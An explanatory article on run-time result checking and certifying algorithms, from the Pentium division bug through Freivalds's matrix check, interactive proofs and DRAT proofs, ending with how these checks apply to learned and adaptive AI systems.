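# Run-time monitoring and self-checking of software, and its use on adaptive AI systems

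## Proof, testing and checking at run time

Run-time checking means judging a program's answers or actions while people are using it. It supplements the work developers do before release, and developers can rely on it heavily when software is too large to prove correct. A run-time check is usually a small program. It may test whether an answer meets a condition that every right answer meets, follow the order of events in a long run, or count errors over months of use.

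The division error in Intel's Pentium processor became public in 1994. Intel had not caught it in testing before release, although a single multiplication is enough to expose it.

### The Pentium division error

The Pentium, on sale from 1993, divided numbers using a fast variant of long division in base 4. At each step the chip took the leading bits of the divisor and of the current remainder and looked up the next digit of the quotient in a table. Five entries in the table held 0 instead of 2. When a division used one of them, the later steps could not correct the error. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, encountered the fault during a computation on prime numbers and publicised it at the end of October 1994.

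Coe, a chip designer at another company, then used a list of failed divisions to work out how the divider must operate. According to his *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, his model predicted a large error for 4195835 divided by 3145727. He had no Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop and tried the division there. The correct quotient begins 1.3338204, but the Pentium returned 1.3337391. Multiplying that answer by the divisor gives 4195579, which is 256 too low.

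Such errors were rare on random data. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) put the rate at one in about 9 billion random divisions in double precision, the usual format with 15 to 16 significant decimal digits. At that rate, an error would occur once every 75 minutes of continuous division. In the shorter single-precision format, the rate was one in 40 billion.

Real data are seldom random, though, and the rate of faulty divisions depended heavily on the data. Pratt wrote a program that started with only the number 1 and built new numbers by random additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Twelve of its roughly 50 million divisions were faulty, or about one in 4 million. When he divided small whole numbers after subtracting one millionth from each, about one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million.

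Intel estimated that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, suggested it would happen every few days. *Intel's $475 million error*, a later study of the chip's circuits under a microscope, mostly supports Intel's view of the practical harm, since Nicely appears to be the only person who noticed the fault in actual use. Intel replaced the chips anyway, at a cost of $475 million.

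### Three sources of trust

The *program under test* is the program whose answers or actions someone is checking, usually through its inputs and outputs alone. It may be written by hand or learned from data. The Pentium's divider is hardware, but the same ideas apply to it. A *specification* is a statement of what the program should do, precise enough for someone to build a check from it. For division, the specification is that the quotient times the divisor equals the dividend, up to rounding.

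A proof establishes that every possible execution meets the specification, given certain assumptions. It covers the design, and its assumptions have to hold on the real machine. Martin Leucker, a computer scientist who works on run-time methods, points out that a program verified in advance may still misbehave when it runs, because the compiler has a bug or because timing and memory differ from what the proof assumed. Proofs also take a lot of work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey article, cites a compiler optimisation of 1,000 lines whose proof took 10,000 lines of machine-checkable script and more than a year of an expert's time. Model checking, which explores all the states of a system automatically, is limited by how quickly the number of states grows. A system of *m* concurrent components with two states each can have 2<sup>*m*</sup> states.

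Whether a proof would have prevented the Pentium's division bug depends on what caused it. Intel blamed a script that dropped entries while copying the table into the chip. If so, a proof of the division method would not have prevented the bug, because the error was introduced after the design. The study of the circuits found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that fits a mistake in a mathematical bound much better than a copying error. If the design did contain that mistake, a machine-checked proof of the table should have caught it.

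Pratt thinks that proofs checked by hand are worse than useless, because an engineer who has gone through one feels little need for a machine-checked proof. It is unclear whether this happened at Intel. Robert Colwell, the architect of a later Intel processor, wrote that the engineers had a faulty proof, but *Intel's $475 million error* rejects his account. He wrote that the Pentium inherited its table from an earlier chip, but that chip had no such table.

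Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and establishes only how it behaves on those inputs. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Pratt draws a narrower lesson from the Pentium. Careful testers try to exercise every part of a design that any input can reach, but if they wrongly believe that no input reaches five cells of a table, they write no test for those cells, however carefully they test the rest.

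Random inputs do not depend on the testers' beliefs, but finding a rare error takes many of them. At Pratt's rate, a million random divisions have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of hitting an error. A 95% chance requires about 27 billion divisions, which take just under four hours. This was practical even in 1994. After Nicely's announcement, the programmer Andreas Kaiser computed about 25 billion reciprocals of random numbers and found 23 that were wrong.

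A run-time check tests the actual answer being used. Multiplying the quotient by the divisor requires no knowledge of the Pentium's table or algorithm, and it works equally well on inputs that no tester thought of. However, the multiplication must be right, and someone must decide how large a discrepancy to accept. Andrew Schulman, who introduced Coe's article, did the same division on a cheap eight-digit calculator, multiplied back and got 4195834.8. The calculator was working properly, and the missing 0.2 was due to rounding.

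A checker that tolerated a discrepancy of only 0.1 would therefore have raised a *false alarm*, an alarm when nothing is wrong. Too large a tolerance leads to a *miss*, no alarm when something is wrong. A checker that accepts any relative error below one in a million would catch Coe's division, where the error is about one part in 16,000. It would miss the reciprocal that first troubled Nicely, which the Pentium got right to eight significant digits. Nearly every run-time check has a setting like this, and changing it to reduce one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

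An alarm also leaves the user without an answer. For the Pentium, Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler devised a remedy that detects divisors that might trigger the bug and, in those cases, multiplies the dividend and divisor by a suitable constant before dividing. Pratt reports that with this remedy the chip never performs an erroneous division. But unlike the multiplication check, it requires a detailed understanding of the bug.

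### When nobody knows the right answer

Testers usually need something to compare an output with. The simplest is a *reference answer*, an answer already trusted to be right. Nicely had one for the reciprocal of 824,633,702,441, because his older computers agreed on a value. Three Pentiums gave a different value. He had no reference answer for the sum he was trying to estimate, that of the reciprocals of the twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two). Mathematicians knew that this sum existed but did not know its value very accurately.

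Testers often have no correct answer to check a program's output against, because people often write programs to find answers they don't have. A second program could supply an answer, but it may be just as slow or just as doubtful, and if both programs rest on the same mistaken idea, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. In other cases an expert could judge each output, but checking more than a small sample this way would be too expensive. And a task such as summarising a document has no single right output to store for comparison.

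Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, distinguish two ways of testing. In the usual one, the tester prepares pairs of inputs and expected outputs. In the other, the tester prepares only inputs and attaches a separate procedure, called a test oracle, that checks the output. The multiplication check is an oracle that needs no reference answer, because the specification gives a relation between the input and any right output. Much of the theory of run-time checking is about finding relations like this one, which take less computation to verify than the answer takes to produce.

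### What a guarantee can cover

Run-time methods differ considerably in what they guarantee. The strongest guarantee is that one particular answer is correct. For example, a check can show that a quotient is right for a particular dividend and divisor, but not that the next division will be right.

A guarantee on average over random inputs does not ensure a correct result for any particular input. The Pentium's division fault is deterministic, so 4195835 divided by 3145727 comes out wrong every time. An engineer could truthfully certify fewer than one error in a billion random double-precision divisions, and a user who needed that quotient would still never get it. The guarantee also holds only for the input distribution it assumes. The same chip erred once in 9 billion divisions, once in 4 million or once in 400, depending on where the numbers came from.

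Some requirements concern the order of events, and checking each answer separately cannot show whether they are met. A payment may have the correct amount and recipient and still be a violation because it went out before anyone approved it. Checking such a requirement means checking the *trace*, the recorded sequence of events in one run of a system. A guarantee about a trace covers only the events recorded so far, so Leucker and Schallhart want a monitor to have at least three possible verdicts: the property holds, it is broken, or it is still undecided.

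Finally, an operator may want a guarantee over a period of operation, for instance that this month's error rate is below 1%. This is a statistical claim about actual use, like the one Intel and IBM disputed. Supporting it requires enough observed cases, a way to find out which were errors, and an allowance for *drift*, a change over time in the inputs or the error rate.

| Mechanism | What it works from | What the guarantee covers |
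|---|---|---|
| Result checker | The input and the program's answer | That one answer |
| Certificate | The answer and extra output that makes it easy to confirm | That one answer |
| Self-tester | The program's own answers on random inputs, compared with one another | The error rate, on average over those inputs |
| Self-corrector | Several answers from a program that is right on most inputs | One answer, right with high probability |
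| Trace monitor | The events of a run as they occur | That trace, up to the latest event |
| Fallback controller | An alarm from a monitor, after which a simpler component takes over | The rest of that run, if the alarm comes in time |
| Statistical monitor | Inputs and outcomes collected during use | The error rate over a period |

A self-tester can test some programs without reference answers because the functions they compute satisfy simple laws. For example, if *f* is linear, then *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) must equal *f*(*x* + *y*), so a program for *f* that often breaks this rule on random inputs is often wrong.

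### A short history

Programmers were building checks into their software well before there was a theory of them. *Design of self-checking software* (1975) describes how systems that need extreme reliability can check for infinite loops and illegal branches, and check the integrity of data values and data structures. It recommends keeping only the most cost-effective checks and moving them into hardware where possible. Similar engineering work continued through the 1980s.

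Starting in 1988, Manuel Blum and his co-authors formalized the idea mathematically. They defined a checker as an efficient randomized program that accepts or rejects another program's result with a known, small probability of error. Self-testing and self-correcting programs followed within a few years, and by the late 1990s other researchers had programs for difficult graph problems that produced certificates along with their answers. In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, Blum and Wasserman (1996) proposed embedding suites of checkers in hardware and software.

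Runtime verification, the study of checking traces against stated properties, grew separately out of model checking. The first workshop under that name met in Paris on 23 July 2001, according to the computer-science bibliography dblp (*1st RV@CAV 2001*). Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues (2018), in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, trace the field to that workshop, which became a conference in 2010. Blum's successors still look mainly at answers, while the runtime verification community looks mainly at sequences of events.

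### Why learned systems revive the interest

Leucker and Schallhart expected run-time methods to matter most for systems that adapt, because their behaviour depends on their surroundings and changes over time, which makes it hard to analyse before they run. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification?*, described the same difficulty in certification. Certifiers traditionally want the software and all its supporting documents in final form, but developers increasingly leave the final configuration until the software is loaded or already running. Late configuration complicates the assurance case, an explicit argument from evidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

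These reasons come from work on self-managing software and services assembled from parts, done years before language models, but they also apply to adaptive AI systems. A developer who trains a program to find tumours in scans has no formula for which pixels make a tumour. The developer uses labelled examples instead of a specification, and these don't define the correct output for a scan unlike any of them. The behaviour can also change after release. A supplier may retrain the model, or an operator may give it new instructions, tools or stored data, and the earlier test results then describe a system that is no longer in use.

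A run-time check can still work after such a change because it depends on the specification, not on how the program works. Multiplying back works equally well as a check on the faulty Pentium and the repaired one. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* makes the same point about sorting, where one verified validator works for every sorting program that supplies the required certificate. Learned systems are harder to check because only part of what people want from them has been written down in a form that can be checked. Suppose a company uses a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses the actions, to pay its invoices, with a rule that no payment may exceed a set limit. A check of that rule still works after the supplier replaces the model, but it will let through a payment to the wrong person if the amount is within the limit.

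## Checking a single answer

A *result checker* is an algorithm that decides whether a program's answer on a given input is right. For example, it can check a division by multiplying back. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) gave a general definition, so that researchers could ask which other problems have such a check.

### The definition

A checker for a problem receives an input *x* and a whole number *k* that sets how much confidence the user wants. It can toss coins, and it can run the program under test, *P*, on *x* and on any other inputs. It then outputs CORRECT or BUGGY. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, set out the two conditions it must meet for every program *P* that always halts, every *x* and every *k*:

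- If *P* is right on every input, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.
- If *P*'s answer on *x* is wrong, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

These probabilities come from the checker's coin tosses alone, so the guarantee holds for every input, however unusual. With *k* = 20, a wrong answer gets past the checker less than once in a million times. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong can be much higher, because it also depends on how often *P* is wrong. If *P* were wrong on every input, the checker would accept very few answers, but every answer it accepted would be wrong.

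A program may also be right on *x* but wrong elsewhere, in which case the definition allows either verdict (see the textbook chapter *Interactive proofs*). A verdict of BUGGY therefore means that *P* has a bug somewhere, but its answer on *x* may still be right.

A checker could trivially satisfy the definition so far by running a correct program for the problem and comparing the answers. Kompella and Adleman exclude this with the "little-oh rule". The checker's running time, not counting the time *P* takes to reply, must grow more slowly than that of any program that solves the problem, so that the ratio of the two tends to zero as inputs get larger. If the speed of the best possible program is unknown, they compare the checker with the best one known.

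The rule keeps checking fast. It also keeps the checker from being just a second program that could make the same mistakes as *P*, because a checker without enough time to solve the problem has to use some other property of the right answer. Under this rule, some tasks have no useful checker. For example, adding up a column of numbers takes one pass over the data, and so does any check that looks at every number, so a user might as well add them up again.

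### Freivalds's check of a matrix product

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the school method takes *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. In 1979 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster way to check the result. *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection*, by Turmon, Granat and colleagues, cites his method as an early case of result checking. Given matrices *A* and *B* and a claimed product *C*, the checker picks a random vector *x* whose entries are 0 or 1. It computes *Bx*, multiplies it by *A*, and compares the result with *Cx*. If *C* = *AB*, the two always agree.

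Suppose the program multiplies *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and returns [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

| Vector *x* | *Bx* | *A*(*Bx*) | *Cx* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error exposed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |

Multiplying *C* by the vector (1, 0) gives its first column, which is correct, so this check misses the wrong entry. Of the other two possible vectors, (1, 1) reveals the error and (0, 0) does not, so the checker detects it with probability one half.

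One round of the check misses any wrong product with probability at most 1/2. Let *D* = *C* − *AB*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. The check misses the error only if every entry of *Dx* is zero, including the one in row *i*. Suppose all the entries of *x* except the *j*th have been chosen. Row *i* of *Dx* then equals some fixed number if the *j*th entry is 0, and that number plus *d* if it is 1. Since *d* is not zero, at most one of these values can be zero, which gives the bound of 1/2. The probability that *k* independent rounds all miss the error is therefore at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

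Each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3*n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications. For *n* = 1,000 that is 3 million, compared with a billion for the school method. Twenty rounds take 60 million, or 6% of the work of redoing the product, and miss a wrong product less than once in a million times. The check is also faster than the fastest known algorithms for large matrices, which need about *n*<sup>2.37</sup> steps. But nobody has ruled out an algorithm that needs only about *n*<sup>2</sup>, so the check obeys the little-oh rule only relative to the algorithms known today.

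The proof assumes that the program produces *C* without access to *x*. If the program had access to *x*, and *x* was (1, 0), it could fill the second column of *C* with any values and still pass the check.

### Checking a sort

A sorted list must be in order, and it must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Gyurova (2015) writes in *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms* that programmers often forget the second requirement. If the input is 1, 5, 2, the output 1, 2, 4 is in order and has the right length, but the 5 has become a 4. Checking that every output item occurs in the input catches this error but still accepts the wrong output 1, 2, 2. She found that even some examples supplied with formal verification tools compare the two lists only as sets, which ignores repeats.

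Checking the order takes one pass. Comparing sums is a quick way to check the contents, but it can miss errors, since 1, 3, 4 has the same sum as 1, 5, 2. In a safer test, the checker picks a random number *r*, multiplies together (*r* − 1), (*r* − 5) and (*r* − 2) for the input, does the same with the output's items, and compares the two products. For the output 1, 3, 4, the products differ by 2(*r* − 1), so the test misses the error only when *r* = 1. To keep the numbers small, the checker can work with remainders modulo a prime *p* larger than any item. Two lists of *n* items with different contents then give equal products for fewer than *n* of the *p* possible values of *r*. With a million items and a prime near 2<sup>61</sup>, the chance of a miss is below one in 2 trillion.

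The whole check takes time proportional to *n*, while sorting by comparisons takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps. The check never runs the sorting program again, so it works however that program behaves on other lists. But it compares the output only with the specification it was built for. Some users need a stable sort, which keeps records with equal keys in their original order. Gyurova notes that a checker for ordinary sorting may not detect when a program breaks this rule.

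### Asking the program more questions

Some answers are too short to check on their own. For example, a program that tests whether two graphs are isomorphic answers only yes or no. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the graphs. But the problem does have a polynomial-time checker, which works by running the program on other graphs.

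Suppose *P* answers that *G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub> are isomorphic. The checker uses *P* to find the renumbering. It marks one point of *G*<sub>1</sub> by attaching extra points in a distinctive pattern, then tries the same mark on each point of *G*<sub>2</sub> in turn until *P* answers that the marked graphs are isomorphic. It keeps those two marks and goes on to the next point. Once every point has a partner, the checker compares the lines of the two graphs directly. If it finds no partner for some point, or if the lines do not match, it outputs BUGGY.

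If *P* answers that the graphs are not isomorphic, the checker has no renumbering to find, so it tosses a coin to choose *G*<sub>1</sub> or *G*<sub>2</sub>, shuffles the numbering of the chosen graph to make a new graph *H*, and runs *P* on *G*<sub>1</sub> and *H*. If the original graphs are not isomorphic, a correct program answers yes exactly when *H* came from *G*<sub>1</sub>. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks just like a shuffled copy of the other, so any reply from *P* matches the coin with probability 1/2, and the replies match in all of *k* rounds with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

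Kompella and Adleman's checker for modular exponentiation, the main computation in the RSA cryptosystem, relies even more on the program's other answers. The program *P* computes the remainder when *a*<sup>*b*</sup> is divided by *m*. Since *a*<sup>*b*</sup> times *a*<sup>*f*</sup> equals *a*<sup>*b*+*f*</sup>, the checker can pick a random *f* and compare *P*'s answers for the three exponents. For example, 3<sup>4</sup> leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7. If *P* returns 5 instead, choosing *f* = 2 exposes the mistake. The remainders of 3<sup>2</sup> and 3<sup>6</sup> are 2 and 1, but 5 times 2 is 10, which leaves remainder 3 instead of 1.

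This comparison is informative only if *P* is right for most exponents, so the checker tests that first, starting with squaring and working up to longer exponents. The number of calls to *P* grows as log log *b*, while the best known method of computing the answer takes on the order of log *b* multiplications. For a 2,048-bit exponent, that is 11 versus 2,048, though the checker repeats its tests many times at each level, so the actual reduction is smaller. *P* must also always give the same output for the same input. A program whose outputs depend on earlier inputs could pass the tests and then fail on the input being checked.

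### Which problems have checkers

The coin-tossing test for graphs comes from the theory of interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time tosses coins and questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power. If a claim is true, some prover can convince the verifier with high probability, but if it is false, no prover can do so except with small probability.

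A checker is a verifier that uses *P* as its prover. *P* solves only its own problem, but the prover in an interactive proof may have to do harder computations. A yes-or-no problem therefore has a checker if both its yes and no answers have interactive proofs in which the prover only needs to solve the problem itself. According to *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015), Blum and Kannan turned this into an exact characterisation by using proofs in which the prover's replies cannot depend on earlier questions.

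Some very hard problems pass this test. *Interactive proofs* lists the permanent, which is computed like the determinant of a matrix but with every minus sign in the formula changed to a plus, and the problem of deciding whether a logical formula full of "for all" and "there exists" is true. A program that solves either problem can also do the prover's work, as can a program for the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. However, a problem is checkable only if both its yes answers and its no answers can be verified in exponential time from a suitable proof.

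The best-known gap is further down, at the NP-complete problems. These are the hardest of the problems whose yes answers have short proofs. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. If *P* answers yes, the checker can look for such a choice by fixing the variables one at a time and running *P* on what is left of the formula, then evaluate the formula to confirm the result. No comparable method is known for checking a no answer.

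Interactive proofs for that answer do exist. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes how the prover shows that the number of satisfying choices is zero. For example, the formula "*x* and *y*" has one satisfying choice. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula becomes the polynomial *xy*, and adding up its values over all four choices gives the count. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the count is 0.

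The verifier asks for the sum over *y* alone, as a polynomial in *x*. The true polynomial is *x*·0 + *x*·1 = *x*. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which contradicts the claim, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as the constant 0. The verifier picks a random number *r* below a large prime *p* and compares the true value at *r*, which is *r*, with 0. They agree only if *r* = 0, which happens with probability 1/*p*. No other false polynomial gives the prover a better chance, because two different straight lines meet at most once. With more variables, the verifier replaces them with random numbers one at a time until it can evaluate the polynomial itself.

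With *n* variables, the prover must add up as many as 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> values, at points that are usually neither 0 nor 1. A satisfiability program determines only whether a satisfying assignment exists, and nobody knows how to compute these sums from its answers.

No one yet knows whether satisfiability has a checker. Hirahara and Santhanam, in *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity*, call the existence of such checkers for NP a "long-standing open question". Mahmoody and Xiao (2009), in *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT*, showed that satisfiability has a checker if a randomized reduction can build one-way functions (easy to compute, hard to invert) on the hardness of NP-complete problems alone. Whether cryptography can rest on that hardness is also unsolved.

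More recent work avoids the difficulty by having the solver produce a proof of its answer. In *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026), the solver keeps this proof, which may be far too large to send, and the verifier queries the solver about it. Solvers used in practice often output the whole proof as a certificate. Neither approach gives a checker in Blum and Kannan's sense, because both require the program to supply more than its yes-or-no answers.

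### Rounding and stored randomness

The checks above compare exact numbers, and most of them generate new random numbers each time. A computer that processes sensor signals rounds its results and may have to finish each check within a fixed time. *Software reliability via run-time result-checking* (Wasserman and Blum, 1997) adapted checkers to these conditions. It proposed *stored randomness*, in which the checker generates random numbers and does the preliminary calculations before the system starts, then reuses the results in many checks. Its case study was a general linear transformation of real numbers, with the Fourier transform as the example.

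The Fourier transform converts a signal *x* of *n* measurements into a vector *y* of *n* frequency components. Each component is a fixed weighted sum of the measurements, so *y* = *Wx* for a known matrix *W*. To check *y*, the checker chooses a random vector *r* and tests whether *r*·*y* equals (*rW*)·*x*. Computing *rW* takes as much work as a Fourier transform, but *rW* does not depend on the signal, so the checker can compute it once and store it. Each check then takes about 2*n* multiplications, while a fast Fourier transform takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps.

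For *n* = 2 the transform returns the sum and the difference of the measurements, so (3, 1) becomes (4, 2). With *r* = (2, 5), the stored vector is (7, −3), and both sides of the comparison equal 18. If a fault changes the output to (4, 3), the side computed from the output becomes 23 while the other stays at 18. The simpler choice *r* = (1, 1) gives the stored vector (2, 0), so the second measurement has no effect on the check, and the wrong output (3, 3) passes.

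If *r* is reused, a fault that escapes the check once may escape every time it recurs, whereas with fresh random numbers the next check will probably catch it. Anyone who learns the stored vector can also design an error that passes the check. Accidental faults are less likely to pass than errors designed this way.

Turmon and colleagues, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied checks for accidental faults. They wanted to run ordinary commercial processors in space, where radiation can flip bits during a calculation. In simulations, they flipped one random bit in half of the runs and then applied checks to matrix operations and Fourier transforms. A fixed tolerance for rounding error did badly, because the error grows with the size of the numbers. Scaling the tolerance to the inputs worked much better. Textbook bounds on rounding error were too loose to use as thresholds, by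 several orders of magnitude for typical matrices, because rounding errors usually cancel out. Turmon and colleagues therefore set the threshold by experiment.

In the trials, the scaled checks raised no false alarms and caught well over 99% of the matrix faults that changed a number by more than one part in 10<sup>10</sup>. About 30% of the flipped bits made smaller changes, many of which were indistinguishable from rounding. The Fourier check, which used one stored random vector, caught every fault larger than one part in 10<sup>11</sup>. Detection fell to between 60% and 90% on matrices chosen to be numerically difficult.

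Some of these checks cover only part of the specification. For example, one operation splits a matrix into two factors, one of which must be orthogonal (its columns are at right angles to one another and have length 1). Its check confirms that the factors multiply back to the original matrix, but not that either factor has the right form.

### Checkers in hardware, and what they cost

In 1996, Blum and Wasserman proposed embedding checkers and correctors in any arithmetic processor to catch and repair wrong multiplication and division results throughout the life of the chip. These would handle errors from any cause, including design mistakes like the Pentium's and parts that wear out.

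The DIVA processor design, which Gyurova describes, pairs an unreliable processor with a simpler, more reliable one and compares their results after every instruction. Checking only the final answer takes much less computation. In her own system, fast but unreliable machines, such as overclocked ones, solve the problem and a slower, reliable machine checks the result. On problems of practical size, sorting took 35 times as long as checking the sort. The ratio was about 10,000 for systems of linear equations, 100,000 for satisfiability and a million for linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The satisfiability figure covers only formulas that have a solution, because checking a proof that none exists can take longer than running the solver.

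These savings depend on the checker being correct. Gyurova tested her checker with a tool that searches all inputs up to a limited size for a wrong answer the checker accepts or a right one it rejects. This is much less work than proving the solver correct, but it does not rule out checker errors on larger inputs.

### What carries over to learned systems

Freivalds's check and the sorting check work just as well on a neural network's output as on a hand-written routine's, because neither runs the program again. Checkers that run the program on further inputs are poorly suited to learned systems, because they are guaranteed to accept a correct answer only if the program is right on every input. Suppose a model answers graph isomorphism questions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. When it correctly answers that two graphs differ, it has only a 36% chance of passing 20 rounds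 of the coin-tossing test, so the checker would reject most of its correct answers.

Blum and Kannan's definition assumes that the problem settles which answers are right, but much of what people ask of language models does not meet this assumption. For a request like "Write a helpful reply", what helps depends on the person asking and on facts that may not be in the request. Without a specification, no one can state the condition that the checker must reject wrong answers. A second model can grade the reply, but developers have to measure how often it misses a bad one. Repeating Freivalds's check with a new random vector halves the chance of missing an error, but grading the same reply again does not reliably do so, because the grader may overlook the same mistake each time.

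Tests are a partial checker for code. If a developer asks a model for a sorting function and runs it on 50 lists with known answers, a failure shows that either the code or the test is wrong. A pass shows much less, since a function that had stored the 50 answers would also pass. For sorting, the developer can do better by keeping the result checker on while the code is in use, so that it checks every list the function returns. But few requests for software come with a specification as complete as the one for sorting.

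## Answers that come with a certificate

A *certificate* is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm an answer. A sorting program can supply one with little extra work by reporting where each item of the sorted list stood in the input. For the input 5, 2, 9, the output 2, 5, 9 comes with the positions 2, 1, 3. The checker confirms that the output is in order, that each item matches the input at its reported position, and that no position appears twice, which it checks by ticking them off. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* gives a 14-line checker of this kind and verifies it with a proof assistant. Like the test with random products, the checker takes time proportional to the length of the list, but it uses no random numbers and never accepts a wrong output.

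### Certifying algorithms

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) calls an algorithm *certifying* if it returns a certificate with every answer. A checker receives the input *x*, the answer *y* and the certificate *w*. It must be sound, meaning that no *w* can make it accept a wrong *y*. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless, so a good checker is also as complete as possible, meaning that some certificate should make it accept a right answer. Blum and Kannan mostly wanted to check programs without changing them, whereas a certifying algorithm usually takes some extra programming.

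Their first example is testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that one can colour its points red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. A bare yes or no gives the user nothing to check. A certifying program returns the colouring if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, it returns an odd cycle, a closed route along an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate along a route, so a trip around an odd cycle would give the starting point both colours.

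Suppose four points form a square with the lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. The program colours point 1 red, its neighbours 2 and 4 green, and then point 3 red. Every line joins two different colours, so the program returns this colouring. Now add the diagonal 1–3. The program again colours point 1 red, then colours its neighbours 2, 3 and 4 green, so the line 2–3 has two green ends. The program has recorded which point gave each of the others its colour, so it traces 2 and 3 back to point 1 and returns the cycle 1–2–3. The checker confirms that the three lines exist, that they form a closed route, and that their number is odd. The user does not need to know how the program found the cycle, or that every graph without a valid colouring contains an odd cycle.

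Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach after finding a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. In 1991 the library gained a program that decides whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn with no lines crossing. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) reports that in 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a planar drawing of it. They needed some days to find the bug. The program already supplied a drawing when it declared a graph planar, but it gave no evidence when it declared one non-planar. They added a routine that finds one of two small non-planar graphs inside any non-planar graph, possibly with extra points along its lines. A theorem of 1930 guarantees that one of the two is always there, but a user checking an answer only needs to see that neither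 can be drawn without crossings.

By 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for the usual problems in an introductory course.

### Proofs that a formula has no solution

Satisfiability solvers return a solution if the formula has one. If it has none, many solvers write a proof of that in the DRAT format. These proofs matter because the common solvers are highly optimised programs that nobody has formally verified.

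A solver works on a list of clauses. Each clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must be true. Suppose the clauses are "*x* or *y*", "*x* or not *y*", "not *x* or *y*" and "not *x* or not *y*". A two-line proof shows that no values of *x* and *y* satisfy all four. The first line adds the clause "*x*". The checker tests this line by assuming that *x* is false. The first clause then requires *y* to be true and the second requires it to be false, so *x* must be true. The second line adds the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. The checker confirms this line from the third and fourth clauses, which contradict each other when *x* is true.

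Proofs from real problems can have many millions of lines. DRAT lets a solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves the checker time and memory. It also lets the solver add some clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones but cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. For most lines, a DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that produce the contradiction. A newer format, LRAT, lists these clauses in order, so its checker only has to follow the list and can be simple enough to verify formally.

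A certificate that a problem has no solution can be vastly larger than a certificate that it has one. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied how far the whole numbers, starting from 1, can be coloured with two colours so that no three numbers with *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup> = *c*<sup>2</sup> all have the same colour. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, and the certificate is a list of 7,824 colours. Adding 7,825 makes it impossible, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes.

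### What the user still has to trust

A certificate lets users trust the checker and the specification instead of the program. This can save a great deal of work. For example, an expert took more than a year to prove the compiler optimisation correct. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* reports that another team spent three person-weeks adding 200 lines to such an optimisation, so that each run outputs a certificate that the compiled program behaves the same before and after the change. Unlike the proof, these certificates cover only the programs that someone has compiled.

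Even a short checker can be wrong. One of LEDA's checkers was for matching problems, which Alkassar and colleagues illustrate with a dating service that wants to arrange as many dates as possible without giving any client two. Suppose B could date A or C, and E could date D or F. Every possible date involves B or E, so naming those two clients certifies that no schedule has more than two dates. The published version of the checker omitted the test that no client appears twice. Without that test, a checker would accept a schedule in which B dates both A and C, because it has the maximum of two dates.

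Alkassar and colleagues rewrote the checker in C and proved it correct with verification tools. They had to prove that the code tests the stated conditions, that these conditions imply the matching is as large as possible, and that the lists and arrays in memory correspond to the graphs in the theorem.

A verified checker still covers only what its specification includes. Bartsch and Goerigk (2001), in *Mechanical a-posteriori Verification of Results*, verified a checker for the Relais Master, an expert system that plans electrical tests for the relays controlling German railways. A good plan detects every defect and switches the relays as few times as possible. The checker tests only the first requirement, because safety depends on it, so it may accept a plan that switches relays more often than necessary. Their circuit model also omits diodes, resistors and capacitors.

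When the checker rejects, the user cannot tell from the verdict whether the answer is wrong or only the certificate. For the square with a diagonal, a faulty program might correctly answer "no" but return the cycle 1–2–3–4, which has an even number of lines. The checker would then reject the certificate, and the user would have to discard a correct answer.

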